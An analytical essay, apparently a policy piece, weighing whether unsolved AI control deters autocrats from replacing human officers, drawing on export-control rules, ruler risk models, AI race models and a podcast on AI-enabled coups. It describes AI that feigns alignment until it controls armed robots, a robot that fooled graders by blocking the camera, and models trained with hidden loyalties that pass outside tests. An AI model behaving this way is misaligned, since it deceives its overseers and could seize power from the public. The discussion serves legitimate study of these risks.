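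A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires exporters to get a licence before sending advanced chips to any overseas data centre that they know will supply significant computing power to companies based in Macau or in countries under an American arms embargo, including China (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, 2026). Officials will decide each application on its merits. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence. The rule exempts systems that recommend products or posts to users. It separately requires licences for exports to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, where the bureau sees a high risk that chips will be diverted.

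The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts the threshold for "significant" at 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that combines a chip's speed with the length of the numbers it handles. About 750 Nvidia H100 chips would reach it, far fewer than developers use to train leading models. Data centres that share work as a single network count as one. A Chinese company could presumably still rent smaller amounts from several unconnected data centres, but training a large model across them would be difficult.

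These controls have obvious gaps as a defence against autocracy. The bureau aims to protect American security, so its list follows arms embargoes rather than how countries are governed, and two of the five countries with new licence requirements, Brazil and Indonesia, are democracies. Washington has also adopted a policy of selling Nvidia's H200 chips to China. The Institute for Security and Technology says this helps Chinese developers build better models by giving them high-end chips they would not otherwise have.

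The United States has also dropped its only specific export control on model weights, which Guest and colleagues consider more important to protect than access to computing power. The Biden administration created a control category for certain weights in January 2025 as part of a worldwide licensing scheme. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the scheme, and the November rule formally removes the category. The control had never been in use, so removing it changes little in practice, but it leaves the companies that own the weights largely responsible for protecting them.

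### Early signs from China

The best evidence of how denial affects Chinese developers comes from anonymous industry insiders in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Moonshot, which usually releases a major model every six months, expects to need a year or more if it loses all its computing power abroad. Z.AI missed its planned November release of its next flagship, GLM-5.5. One source blamed the delay partly on American companies' increasingly effective safeguards against distillation, and said the new chip rule could push the release into 2027.

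Restrictions on services therefore seem to have delayed Z.AI before the new chip rule could have had much effect. The other claims are forecasts, made a week after the rule took effect and before any existing data centre had reached its 90-day deadline. Meanwhile, Z.AI released GLM-5.4, built on a model with 750 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). The company says a new design lets it match models with two to three trillion. If so, Chinese developers are again finding ways to get strong performance from fewer resources.

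### What denial cannot do

Efficiency gains of this kind limit how long denial can work. Guest and colleagues expect the cost of reaching a given level of capability to keep falling as chips and methods improve. If the computing power needed falls by two-thirds every year, and export controls hold an autocracy to a tenth of what the leading country has, the autocracy reaches each level about two years after the leader. Holding it to a hundredth would add only about two more years. An interior ministry may not need the best AI in the world. Once some model is good enough to run the capital's police, the ruler only has to wait until he has enough computing power for one like it.

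A few years could still be valuable if other countries used them to prepare, or if the regime fell in the meantime. But denial may make a halt harder to reach. A halt needs China's agreement, and Chinese leaders have less reason to trust a chip treaty proposed by a country that is already using chips to hold them back while building more capable AI itself. The bureau's rule even replaces the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", following an executive order called *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence*.

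Denial also concentrates computing power, a concern that Guest and colleagues raise about restricting large clusters. A leading developer with 25 percent of the world's computing power would need a model three times as good as everyone else's to overpower them. If export controls raised its share to 50 percent, any advantage in quality would be enough. Licensing concentrates power too, because it lets officials decide who may build AI. An honest regulator might use licensing to stop a would-be tyrant, but a president who wanted to seize power could refuse licences to everyone except his allies.

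In Forethought's scenario, a popular leader fills the executive branch with AI that puts his directives first. Export controls would not stop him from using that AI in his own country, because he already has access to the chips and weights, and they would leave foreign governments with less capable AI to resist him. A halt to AI development could restrain him, but only if it bound his own government and somebody could enforce it there.

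## Would rulers hold back from AI they cannot control?

Keeping AI hard to control works against autocracy only if a ruler decides that the AI might turn on him and keeps his human officers. If he replaces them with AI anyway, the public loses officers who might have refused an order and gets an AI that nobody can correct.

No dictator has fully faced this choice, because no AI can yet replace an army or a police force. The evidence comes from how leaders behave when they fear losing power, and from what governments and companies do with AI they know is unreliable.

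### How much risk a ruler would accept

Suppose a ruler cares only about staying in power. Without AI, people overthrow him with probability q over the next few years. If he replaces his officers with AI, that probability changes to r, but there is also a probability m that the AI itself ends his rule. If the two dangers are independent, he survives with probability 1 − q without AI and (1 − r)(1 − m) with it. He deploys the AI if

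(1 − r)(1 − m) > 1 − q,

which is the same as

m < (q − r)/(1 − r).

In this model, the least secure rulers are the hardest to deter. The numbers here and below are invented to illustrate this. A ruler with a 30 percent chance of being overthrown (q = 0.30), which AI would cut to 5 percent (r = 0.05), accepts any AI with less than about a 26 percent chance of ending his rule. If his chance of being overthrown without AI is only 8 percent, he accepts a risk of no more than about 3 percent from the AI.

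This is a problem for the strategy, because the human check is a large part of what makes q high. The less a ruler trusts his army, the more he gains from robots, so one who suspects that his soldiers will stand aside will accept a larger risk to replace them. On the night before Sheikh Hasina fled, somebody in her position might have put the chance of falling at 90 percent. If AI guards on the roads into Dhaka could have cut that to 50 percent, using them would have been worth up to an 80 percent chance of losing power to the guards themselves.

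Even if an AI made the ruler perfectly safe from people (r = 0), it would be worth having only if his chance of losing power to the AI (m) were lower than his existing chance of losing power to people (q). A sufficiently dangerous AI therefore deters every ruler who understands the danger and is not already certain to lose power.

Poor control also makes AI less useful. If the police AI often sends patrols to the wrong streets, it might cut the insecure ruler's risk of overthrow only from 30 to 25 percent, and he would then use it only if the chance of it ending his rule was below 7 percent. This is a better reason to expect caution than fear of a takeover, since a ruler can notice that his police are in the wrong place without understanding AI. But the reason weakens as AI improves, because a system capable of seizing a country could presumably police it very well for as long as it chose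 to.

A ruler can also proceed in stages. He might give the AI surveillance reports this year, patrol schedules next year and armed robots after that, and stop if anything went wrong. Each step would look safe because the previous one had gone well, but an AI that was waiting to act until it controlled the robots would give him no reason to stop before then.

### Gambling to stay in power

Downs and Rocke (1994), in *Conflict, Agency, and Gambling for Resurrection*, analyse a similar bet in wartime. A chief executive knows more about a foreign conflict than the people he answers to. Because they cannot tell whether his decisions were sensible, they judge him by the result. If he is losing and expects them to remove him for stopping, he fights on, even though they would end the war if they knew what he knows. Losing later would leave him little worse off than making peace now, while a lucky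 turn might save him. A ruler who expects to lose power can reason the same way about an AI that might not obey him.

A leader's fate also depends on how they lose office. In *Which Way Out?*, Goemans (2008) found that only about 8 percent of leaders who left office in a regular way suffered exile, prison or death, compared with 80 percent of those removed irregularly, typically in a coup.

To include this in the model, count staying in power as worth 1 to the ruler, losing it to an AI as 0, and losing it to people as u. He then deploys if

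m < (q − r)(1 − u)/(1 − r(1 − u)).

With u = 0, this is the earlier condition. If the insecure ruler could retire safely, and thought retirement worth 60 percent as much as ruling, he would accept only about a 10 percent risk from the AI instead of 26 percent. Elected leaders can usually expect to retire, so they have more to lose from a dangerous AI than a dictator who expects to be executed if he loses power. A credible offer of safe exile might also make the dictator more careful.

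Idi Amin of Uganda took a gamble of this kind in 1978. The economy was collapsing, his soldiers were restless, and he began to purge his inner circle. After his second in command had a highly suspicious car accident, two of the army's best regiments revolted. Amin crushed them, then sent his troops into Tanzania after the survivors. Goemans reports that contemporaries saw the invasion mainly as a way to deal with the threat from Amin's own forces. The invasion failed, and the following year Tanzanian troops took his capital and he fled.

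The revolt suggests that officers who expect to be replaced by robots may act first. If installing the AI made an uprising more likely, r would exceed q, and a ruler who saw this would not deploy the AI. This would protect the public for a while, but his decision would not depend on how controllable the AI was.

Insecure leaders do not always gamble. In an earlier book, *War and Punishment* (2000), Goemans argues that both democracies and dictatorships tend to withdraw from wars they are losing, the dictators because they fear that internal enemies will overthrow them. He argues that mixed regimes, in which several groups compete for power but much of the population has no access to it, are the ones that gamble. His cases are Germany, Britain, France and Russia in the First World War. If dictators were as cautious about AI as they are about losing wars, the strategy would work better than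 the simple model suggests. But a long, losing war weakens a dictator against his enemies at home, while he would install a police AI to strengthen himself against them, so the reason for his caution may not apply to AI.

### The dangerous valley

A ruler's willingness to take risks also affects what happens as control research advances. Guest and colleagues explain the dangerous valley using the example of a company that has built a profitable but risky AI. If the AI is very badly aligned, the company does not release it, because a catastrophe would hurt the company too and the product would probably not work. If the AI is very well aligned, releasing it is fairly safe. In between, the company releases a system that is too dangerous for everybody else, because it expects to gain from the release and would bear only part of the harm from a disaster. Improving a very badly aligned AI to this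 middle level therefore makes a catastrophe more likely.

A ruler is in a similar position. He gets most of the benefit of staying in power, while the rest of the country, or the world, bears most of the harm if the AI takes over. Suppose ten rulers could all cut their risk of overthrow to 5 percent with the same kind of AI. Five of them are insecure (q = 0.30) and five are secure (q = 0.08).

| Chance that the AI ends a ruler's rule | Rulers who deploy it | Expected number of AI takeovers |
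|---|---|---|
| 40 percent | None | 0 |
| 20 percent | The five insecure ones | 1 |
| 2 percent | All ten | 0.2 |

Cutting the takeover risk from 40 to 20 percent leaves the public worse off, because five countries lose their human check and one of those five can be expected to lose its government to AI. Cutting it further to 2 percent makes takeovers rare but also gives the secure rulers obedient AI. Guest and colleagues regard society as mostly safe once control improves past the valley, unless the AI's owner means harm, and here the owner is a dictator.

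Supporters of the strategy can use this as an argument for stopping early. But stopping at 20 percent would leave the world at the worst point for takeovers, and nobody knows where the real valley begins. The valley also moves as AI becomes more capable, because more capable AI protects a ruler better, so r falls and he accepts a higher m. A level of control low enough to deter rulers from using one generation of AI might therefore not deter them from using the next.

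Guest and colleagues suggest licensing as a remedy here too, but in an autocracy the regulator works for the ruler. They also point out that a sufficiently capable model could do harm before deployment, during training or limited use. Deterrence would then have to work before the ruler's engineers began building the model, when everyone knows least about it.

### When the ruler misjudges the risk

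The argument so far assumes that the ruler knows m. If m is 40 percent but the insecure ruler believes it is 5 percent, he installs the AI, so the danger does not deter him.

Alignment research can itself cause this mistake by making a system look aligned when it isn't, which Guest and colleagues call the false sense of security problem. They give the example of a robot that was being trained to grasp objects. It learned to place its gripper between the camera and the object, which fooled the people grading it into thinking it was holding the object. A more capable AI might deliberately behave well until it was in use. Some companies may also do safety work mainly for show.

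Techniques that work on today's models can also mislead people about future ones. In 2023, Microsoft released a blatantly misaligned Bing chatbot, known as Sydney. Guest and colleagues think Microsoft could probably have improved it with existing methods, but that it may have been good for the world that the company didn't. The chatbot did little harm and alerted many people to a problem that the same methods might not solve in stronger systems.

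Only visible failures therefore help a strategy that depends on frightening rulers. Research that only removes the symptoms of misalignment damages the strategy most, because m stays high while the ruler's estimate of it falls. Research that exposes hidden misalignment raises that estimate. It would make sense to continue and publish this research even if researchers held back everything else, though a ruler's engineers could also use it to find and fix the faults.

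The ruler still has to hear the results, and *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?* (Egorov and Sonin, 2026) models how he comes to be badly advised. In the model, a leader chooses how competent his adviser will be. A competent adviser can tell when the regime is vulnerable, and therefore when he would gain by lying to the leader and joining the opposition. A mediocre one cannot be sure that the opposition would win, so he stays loyal. The more a leader has repressed his opponents, the more he has to fear from losing power, and the more he prefers loyalty to competence. Each of his choices is rational, but he ends up in what Egorov and Sonin call an informational bubble.

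Egorov and Sonin give Vladimir Putin as an example. He gave high government posts to as many as seven former bodyguards, and before the 2022 invasion of Ukraine he ignored military and foreign policy experts who did not fully support it. They acknowledge that one can find reasons why even the most disastrous decisions seemed sensible at the time. Their theory explains how a dictator could badly misjudge an AI, but they do not discuss AI.

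Bad advice affects secure and insecure rulers differently. Suppose a new police AI is equally likely to be dangerous, with a 40 percent chance of ending its owner's rule, or fairly safe, with a 2 percent chance. An adviser who is right nine times out of ten warns the insecure ruler that it is dangerous. The ruler then puts the risk at about 36 percent, above the 26 percent he will accept, and keeps his human officers. If the warning comes instead from a loyal but mediocre adviser who is right six times out of ten, he puts the risk at about 25 percent and adopts the AI. The secure ruler, who will accept only a 3 percent risk, would refuse even if the better adviser told him the AI was safe, because he would still put the risk at about 6 percent. Uncertainty makes a secure ruler more cautious, as long as he knows how unreliable his advisers are.

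### Filan and Davidson on the cautious plotter

In the August 2025 AXRP podcast episode *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, host Daniel Filan asked Davidson, who co-wrote Forethought's study of coups, whether fear of misalignment might stop people from attempting a coup. They considered both a president with an army of robots and a company that secretly makes its models loyal to itself.

Filan observed that the president would need only intent alignment, so solving alignment would not prevent his coup. Davidson replied that a president who knew his AI was misaligned would be unwise to give it the robots. But if he wrongly thought it was loyal, the coup would go ahead and he would have prepared the way for an AI takeover. Davidson noted that most people in the field worry about exactly this kind of AI, one that seems aligned but isn't. He therefore doubted that solving alignment would make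 such coups much more likely, though it would increase the risk if everyone knew that the problem had been unsolved until then.

The strategy depends on that exception. It works only if rulers know that nobody can reliably control advanced AI, and still believe it when their own engineers tell them that the latest model passed every test.

Filan was more hopeful about the company, arguing that if it had managed to train a model to hide its loyalty from the rest of the world, it should worry that the model was also hiding something from it. Davidson was not convinced, because the company would have taught the model to pass outsiders' tests but could keep better tests of its own that the model had never practised. He also expected hidden loyalties to become possible before models could deceive their makers unaided, because a company could have a million AIs plan the deception in advance, while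 a scheming model would have to improvise.

Filan gave the example of an AI company head who is 95 percent sure that the model has no secret aims of its own. Such people have comfortable lives, so a coup would not seem worth a one in twenty chance of hastening an AI catastrophe. Davidson answered that the company might already have accepted a 5 percent risk, or 0.5 percent, when it decided to release the model for ordinary business, so a plotter would weigh only the risk that the coup added.

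In the model, too, widespread use of unreliable AI makes each further use easier to accept. If the secure ruler already runs a 5 percent risk from AI that his country uses for other purposes, he compares the police AI with that risk instead of with zero. He would then accept a total risk of up to 8 percent, compared with 3 percent if he started with no AI.

Filan replied that plotters would have to deploy the model more widely than they otherwise would, as well as train it to be loyal. Davidson called this a good point that he had not thought of. He agreed that a company would need to get its AI into the army before its competitors did, and that one that had held back for fear of misalignment would have the same reason to hold back now. This gave him some hope, but he expected companies to deploy their models everywhere without worrying much. Filan conceded that if a coup required only 20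 percent more deployment, the extra risk probably would not change the plotters' decision.

Little of this hope applies to dictators. Davidson thinks a head of state may not need secret loyalties, because he can openly insist that government AI obey him. Such a ruler would not have to teach the AI to deceive anyone, so he would have no special reason to suspect it of deceiving him. Davidson thinks the risk is very large in countries that are already fairly autocratic, such as China and Russia, because their leaders have completed half the steps or more. He said preventing it sometimes felt a bit hopeless.

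### Governments and AI they do not fully trust

Leaders have given machines dangerous powers before. Nielsen cites Dead Hand, a Soviet system designed to launch a nuclear counterattack automatically if an enemy had killed the country's leaders. Accounts differ on how automatic it was. Some describe officers in a bunker who had to take the last step, which would mean the Soviet leaders kept a human check even on this system.

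Either way, Dead Hand shows that an autocracy's leaders were willing to build such a system when they feared sudden destruction. It is weaker evidence about AI, because Dead Hand did one thing, its designers understood how it worked, and it had no aims of its own. It was also meant to act only when its owners were dead, so it could not threaten their power as a police AI could, although a false launch might well have killed them.

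Chinese military writers have often expressed caution about AI. The Washington Times (2023) described a report from an American air force institute in which two Chinese military researchers called ChatGPT a black box that might harm its own users. The report's author concluded that China's army, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), wanted to be the first to use generative AI widely in battle but would not do so until it could fully trust the technology. *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024), from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, reports similar doubts, drawing on 59 articles that Chinese officers, engineers and academics published between 2020 and 2022. Many of these writers worried that untrustworthy AI could start or escalate a war, kill civilians or fire on its own side. Many also worried that China was falling behind the United States.

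The army's newspaper still insists that people must make the decisions. Lim (2026), in *China’s Military Says AI Can’t Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, searched more than 145,000 of its articles. The number that explicitly gave a human commander the final say over AI rose from 45 in 2018 to 153 in 2025, while the number that mentioned AI rose from 967 to 2,513. The usual argument is that only a person can bear responsibility for war. It would also rule out command by a perfectly obedient machine, so it is not really a fear of losing control. Lim adds that an official newspaper shows what the institution is willing to print, not what officers privately believe.

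Their commander-in-chief, Xi Jinping, may see it differently. In January 2026, his government announced investigations of the two most experienced members of the commission that runs the army. Only two of its seven seats are now filled, one by Xi and the other by an officer who made his career in internal discipline and never led troops in the field. At the same time, China is buying AI for targeting and for advising commanders. Lim thinks Xi is purging officers because he distrusts them, and buying AI in the hope that it can make up for them. If Lim is right, Xi is the insecure ruler the model describes, though the AI still advises officers and does not replace them. Lim is inferring Xi's motives, which nobody outside Xi's circle knows.

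The purges may also make the AI less reliable. An officer who has watched his superiors disappear has good reason to exaggerate his unit's readiness, and an AI that relies on his reports will overestimate it too. Systems that use satellite images or sonar are less exposed to this problem. Lim found well over a hundred articles that discuss AI and data quality together, but none that connects bad data with fear of the leader. FPRI (2025), an American think tank, warns that filtered intelligence and too much reliance on AI could give Beijing a false sense of military readiness. In the model, the ruler would underestimate r and accept too much risk from the AI.

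Civilian officials in China have adopted AI quickly. In February 2025, they were encouraged for the first time to use a particular model, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, when making decisions, according to The Star's *Local officials in China told to use DeepSeek AI* (2025). *PRC Deploys DeepSeek Across Local Governments* (Thome, 2025) reports that at least 72 local governments had deployed it by the end of March, though mostly for services to residents and businesses.

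National rules followed that October. The Cyberspace Administration of China's *Guidelines for the Deployment and Application of Artificial Intelligence Large Models* (2025) encourage officials to use AI for 13 kinds of work, including inspection patrols with drones and cameras. Another is law enforcement, where a model can analyse video, write case reports and recommend how to handle a case. The guidelines also warn of "hallucinations", a model's confident false statements. They restrict AI to a supporting role, require on-screen warnings and list human review among the safeguards. Under the guidelines, county governments should in principle use the same models as their superiors rather than build their own.

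Chinese officials therefore know the technology is unreliable and use it anyway, with people reviewing its output. This is some evidence that unreliability preserves human jobs in an autocracy, as the strategy predicts. But the guidelines cover false answers, not an AI that might seize power, and the reviewers may do little more than approve what the AI suggests. If errors became rare, the stated reason for keeping the reviewers would disappear.

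The United States has accepted the risk more openly. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued an AI strategy for the Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War. He wrote that the department must accept that moving too slowly is riskier than "imperfect alignment". He wanted the newest models in use within 30 days of their public release, and set up a board that could waive any safeguard not required by statute. The Navy has since adopted the same trade-off, according to The Decoder's *The Pentagon's new AI playbook treats slow adoption as a bigger risk*. Daily users of the military's AI portal rose from 80,000 in December 2025 to 1.5 million in June 2026.

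The department's treatment of Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, suggests that Hegseth meant it. He announced in January that Grok would join the Pentagon's network, days after its sexualised fake images of real people caused an international outcry. Malaysia and Indonesia had blocked Grok, as Michigan Public's *Pentagon is embracing Musk's Grok AI chatbot as it draws global outcry* (2026) reports. In March, Senator Warren's office (2026) objected in a letter to Hegseth that he had reportedly let xAI into classified systems despite concerns at several agencies, including the National Security Agency.

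Hegseth held back from using Claude after Anthropic kept its two limits and officials complained that the model might refuse a task halfway through. A refusal is easy to see and annoys the person giving the order, whereas misalignment may stay hidden until the system has real power. If other governments react the same way, they will reject AI that openly disobeys them and accept AI that only seems obedient, which is nearly the opposite of what the strategy requires.

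The American record is limited evidence about autocrats. Hegseth is hurrying mainly because a rival is making progress, and an American defence secretary does not expect his own army to overthrow him. Most of those 1.5 million people use AI for paperwork or analysis, where a failure would not end anyone's rule. The case does show that a government with lawyers, auditors and a free press can refer to "imperfect alignment" in writing and go ahead with AI anyway.

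### Companies that fear their own AI

AI companies understand the risk better than most rulers will, and they have kept building AI anyway. Guest and colleagues point out that concern about large-scale risks from AI helped inspire the founding of Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI, which went on to lead the development of more capable systems. People who feared the technology may have built it partly because they also feared being left behind.

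A visible failure can make a company withdraw an AI system. In 2016 Microsoft released a chatbot called Tay, and took it down after online trolls got it to write many abusive tweets. But seven years later Microsoft released another chatbot, Sydney. Tay was easy to withdraw because nothing important depended on it. A ruler who had already replaced his police officers with AI could not switch it off as easily.

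Companies also have reasons for caution that a dictator lacks, such as the risk of losing customers or being punished by courts. On the other hand, an abusive chatbot does not endanger a chief executive's job, let alone his life. A ruler whose own AI had attacked somebody might be far more alarmed than Microsoft was.

A company that is afraid of a model can restrict it to internal use, but then it gives up sales. A dictator would sacrifice nothing by doing this, since he doesn't want to share a powerful AI with the public anyway. He could keep it in his own office, let it advise him on whom to trust, and believe he was being careful.

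## What happens when states and companies are racing

A ruler without rivals could keep an untrusted AI in the laboratory until his engineers learned to control it. If another country might deploy advanced AI first, waiting could put him at a disadvantage, so he may deploy an AI he would otherwise have refused. Slowing control research lengthens the wait for anyone who insists on controllable AI. In a race, the strategy's success therefore depends on whether competitors wait for control or deploy without it.

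### A race that nobody can sit out

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman imagine n teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest c − s finishes first. Its AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

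Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. At e = 0, teams don't care which of them wins, and at e = 1, they consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning in a rival's place is worth se to it. The cut also makes a disaster more likely if the team wins, which it does with probability 1/n, so the cost is ε/n. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost, at

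s = μ/(en),

or at total safety if that comes to more than 1. With two teams, μ = 1 and e = 1, each takes half the possible precautions and the race ends in disaster half the time. Since all the teams make the same cut, the most capable one wins, as it would have done if nobody had cut anything. They have run a 50 percent risk of disaster without changing the result.

The most capable team also wins if teams know their own capability, or everyone's, but the risk changes. With μ = 1, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

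| | Teams know nobody's capability | Teams know only their own | Teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

In this model, having more teams and more enmity between them makes the race more dangerous. Knowledge of capabilities does too, because a team that knows it is weak cuts precautions to catch up, and a leader that sees a close second cuts them to stay ahead. Extra teams can instead lower the risk if capability matters much more than precautions and each team knows only its own capability. With the importance of capability (μ) at 4 and enmity (e) at 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk slightly, from 4.7 to 4.0 percent, because a weak and reckless team is then less likely to win.

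Armstrong and colleagues hold fixed the speed a team gives up for each unit of safety, but control research changes it. Call this quantity k, so that a team's score is c − ks. Including k is equivalent to dividing μ by k, and in all three columns the risk rises as μ falls. Slowing control research keeps k high, so in this model it can only do harm. In the race between two teams with no information and e = 1, doubling k raises the risk of disaster from 50 to 75 percent, while halving it eliminates the risk.

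The result is so one-sided because every team has to finish its AI and use it. The strategy is meant to deter rulers from doing so, so a fair test has to give them the option to wait.

### When competitors can wait

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states competing for a decisive advantage from a new technology. Each state's knowledge of the technology has three levels, and in each round it has some chance of moving up one. A state can wait, use the most powerful version it knows how to build, or use a weaker version that it understands better. The powerful version is more likely to win the contest, but also more likely to cause a disaster that harms both states. A state at the third level has mastered the technology and runs no risk. A disaster lowers each state's payoff by 1, and losing lowers a state's payoff by e, which is always less than 1, so both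 would rather lose than share a disaster.

Safety research makes a disaster less likely each time a state uses the technology, but it may also persuade states that had been holding back to start using it. Stafford and colleagues call the second effect *risk compensation*, and it can outweigh the first.

In one worked example, enmity is fairly mild (e = 0.3) and one state begins a level ahead. If the most powerful version has more than about a 20 percent chance of causing a disaster each time a state uses it, both states wait, and they use only the weaker version if the laggard catches up. Between about 17 and 20 percent, the laggard still waits, but both use the most powerful version once they are level. Below 17 percent, both use the most powerful version they have straight away.

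Applying their rules, with the other values from the example, gives the chance that the whole race ends in disaster:

| Chance of disaster per use of the most powerful version | Whole race, mild enmity (e = 0.3) | Whole race, strong enmity (e = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| 35% | 4% | 8% |
| 25% | 4% | 27% |
| 15% | 16% | 16% |
| 6% | 6% | 6% |

Suppose researchers cut the danger of each use from 25 to 15 percent. This quadruples the overall risk between mild enemies, because both had been holding back and now start using the technology. It lowers the overall risk between strong enemies from 27 to 16 percent, because they were already using it. Strong enemies would also hold back if each use were dangerous enough, but their threshold is above 30 percent.

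Making AI safety easier to achieve therefore lowers the total danger if rivals would use their most powerful AI regardless, or if the improvement is so large that using that AI is hardly dangerous any more. It raises the total danger if rivals are holding back and the improvement is just large enough for them to go ahead. This resembles the dangerous valley, except that one state's decision to go ahead also pushes the other to take more risk.

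Stafford and colleagues therefore suggest that researchers should sometimes wait to share safety results until these can reduce the risk substantially. Their example is fully autonomous weapons, which they say major powers had held back from fielding for fear of horrific mistakes. Modest improvements might convince governments that such weapons were safe enough while the remaining risk was still large. They also suggest that in other cases researchers might do more good by making a weaker version of a technology safer, so that states choose it over a stronger one. They add that they are not calling safety research harmful in general.

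The advice suits rivals who are only moderately hostile. Enmity between the leading AI powers seems more likely to grow than to shrink, since Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) predicts that the race between them will intensify. A dictator who thinks he would be killed if a foreign rival won has an enmity close to e = 1. To make rivals like these wait, each use would have to be very dangerous, and keeping the danger high but not very high is the worst policy available.

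The figures are also best cases. Where several patterns of behaviour are stable, Stafford and colleagues assume that the states settle on the least risky one, but real rivals may not. Waiting is worthwhile in the model partly because a state that waits may master the technology, and slower control research would delay that reward. But when the researchers removed the possibility of mastery, safer technology still sometimes raised the overall risk, so restraint does not depend entirely on the prospect of mastery. Safer technology also sometimes raised the overall risk when a disaster harmed only the state that caused it, which is closer to the case of a police AI that turns on its own minister.

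### Rivals who are slightly behind

Stafford and colleagues find that a state slightly behind its rival can be more dangerous than one that is level with it, if it hates losing and its inferior technology has a fair chance of working. It expects to lose if it is cautious, so it uses what it has before it understands the risks. The leader may then take more risk too, to finish before the laggard causes a disaster. If the laggard catches up, it can get the same performance from a version of the technology it understands better, and both states become more careful. A state that is hopelessly behind gives up, which is safer still.

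This complicates any strategy of leaving AI control unsolved while restricting an autocracy's access to chips. Holding the autocracy far behind might make it give up, but holding it a year behind could leave it with AI good enough to gamble on and no reliable way to control it. Stafford and colleagues warn against treating the result as a simple guide to whether to widen or narrow such gaps, and suggest that reducing enmity may work better. In their model, lower enmity never makes the race more dangerous.

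*Uncertainty Information and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2024) finds that states compete less when they learn that their capabilities are far apart, but cut safety drastically when they learn that they are close. On balance, it finds races safer when both sides' capabilities are known than when each side knows only its own, unless a small lead is almost enough to decide the race. Armstrong and colleagues are more pessimistic about the effects of such information, but in both models a close and decisive race is dangerous.

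A state that overestimates its rival may also put too much into capability and too little into safety. In 1942, Edward Teller calculated that an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere and end complex life on Earth. His calculation was wrong, but Stafford and colleagues report that physicists kept worrying until the first test in July 1945. The United States had started the project partly for fear of a German bomb, but it went ahead with the test two months after Germany surrendered.

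### Why the careful drop out first

In both models, the competitors are equally averse to disaster. Real competitors differ, and an unsolved control problem holds back those who worry about disaster much more than those who do not.

Suppose that in the race described by Armstrong and colleagues, one team insists on a safety level of 0.9 and the other accepts 0.2. With μ = 1, the careful team wins only if it is at least 0.7 more capable, which happens less than 5 percent of the time, and the race ends in disaster 77 percent of the time. If control research halved how much safety slows a team down, the careful team would win 21 percent of races and the risk of disaster would fall to 65 percent. If the slowdown doubled instead, the careful team could never win. The reckless team's safety level is the same in every case, so the risk changes only because the careful team's chance of winning changes.

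The risk also grows with the number of competitors. If ten developers each have an independent 10 percent chance of wrongly judging a dangerous AI safe enough to use, the chance that at least one of them uses it is 65 percent. Guest and colleagues therefore recommend limiting how many actors can deploy high-risk AI on their own, which is another reason to secure model weights.

Secure, well-informed rulers would be the ones who hold back because they cannot control AI. A desperate neighbour who went ahead might gain a military advantage, and both careful rulers and democracies would have to match it or risk losing a war. The human check might survive longest in countries whose governments were least likely to abuse obedient AI, which is the opposite of the strategy's aim.

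### Anthropic's six-week delay

Anthropic recently held back because its control over AI was not good enough. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) announced on 30 November 2026 that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data. Anthropic wanted the time mainly to better secure the model's weights and improve its alignment. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that no incident prompted the decision and that Amodei was prepared to extend the delay if necessary. The company also moved more than 100 technical staff from work on more capable models to projects such as alignment, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026).

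Amodei called a six-week delay very substantial, because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If slower control research forced Anthropic to wait six weeks before each of its next three models, it would lose 18 weeks, perhaps its whole lead over the nearest American rival, while a company that did not care about alignment would lose no time.

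Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a research group that models AI progress, estimate a much smaller effect on when dangerous AI arrives. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days, though he thinks the group's model slightly underestimates this. Anthropic delayed one training run but did not stop its research, so most of the work that leads to later models continues.

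The model predicts larger effects from another of Amodei's measures. As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using each new leading AI model for research into more capable AI. Lifland estimates that if this practice lasted throughout the period of rapid progress, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which would delay the first milestone by about two months and the second by three and a half to five. Gould and Bostock (2026) use the same group's model in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* and find that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. The delays are modest because researchers would keep using their best existing AI model, which is only slightly worse. All these figures depend on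 one group's assumptions about how AI will speed up its own development, and Lifland stresses that they are very uncertain.

Even a company that takes the unsolved problem of control seriously may therefore delay dangerous AI by only days. Anthropic's decision slows capabilities, whereas the strategy against autocracy would slow control research. In September, Amodei (2026) had argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for developing capabilities more slowly so that work on preventing risks could keep up. Slowing control research would leave that work further behind.

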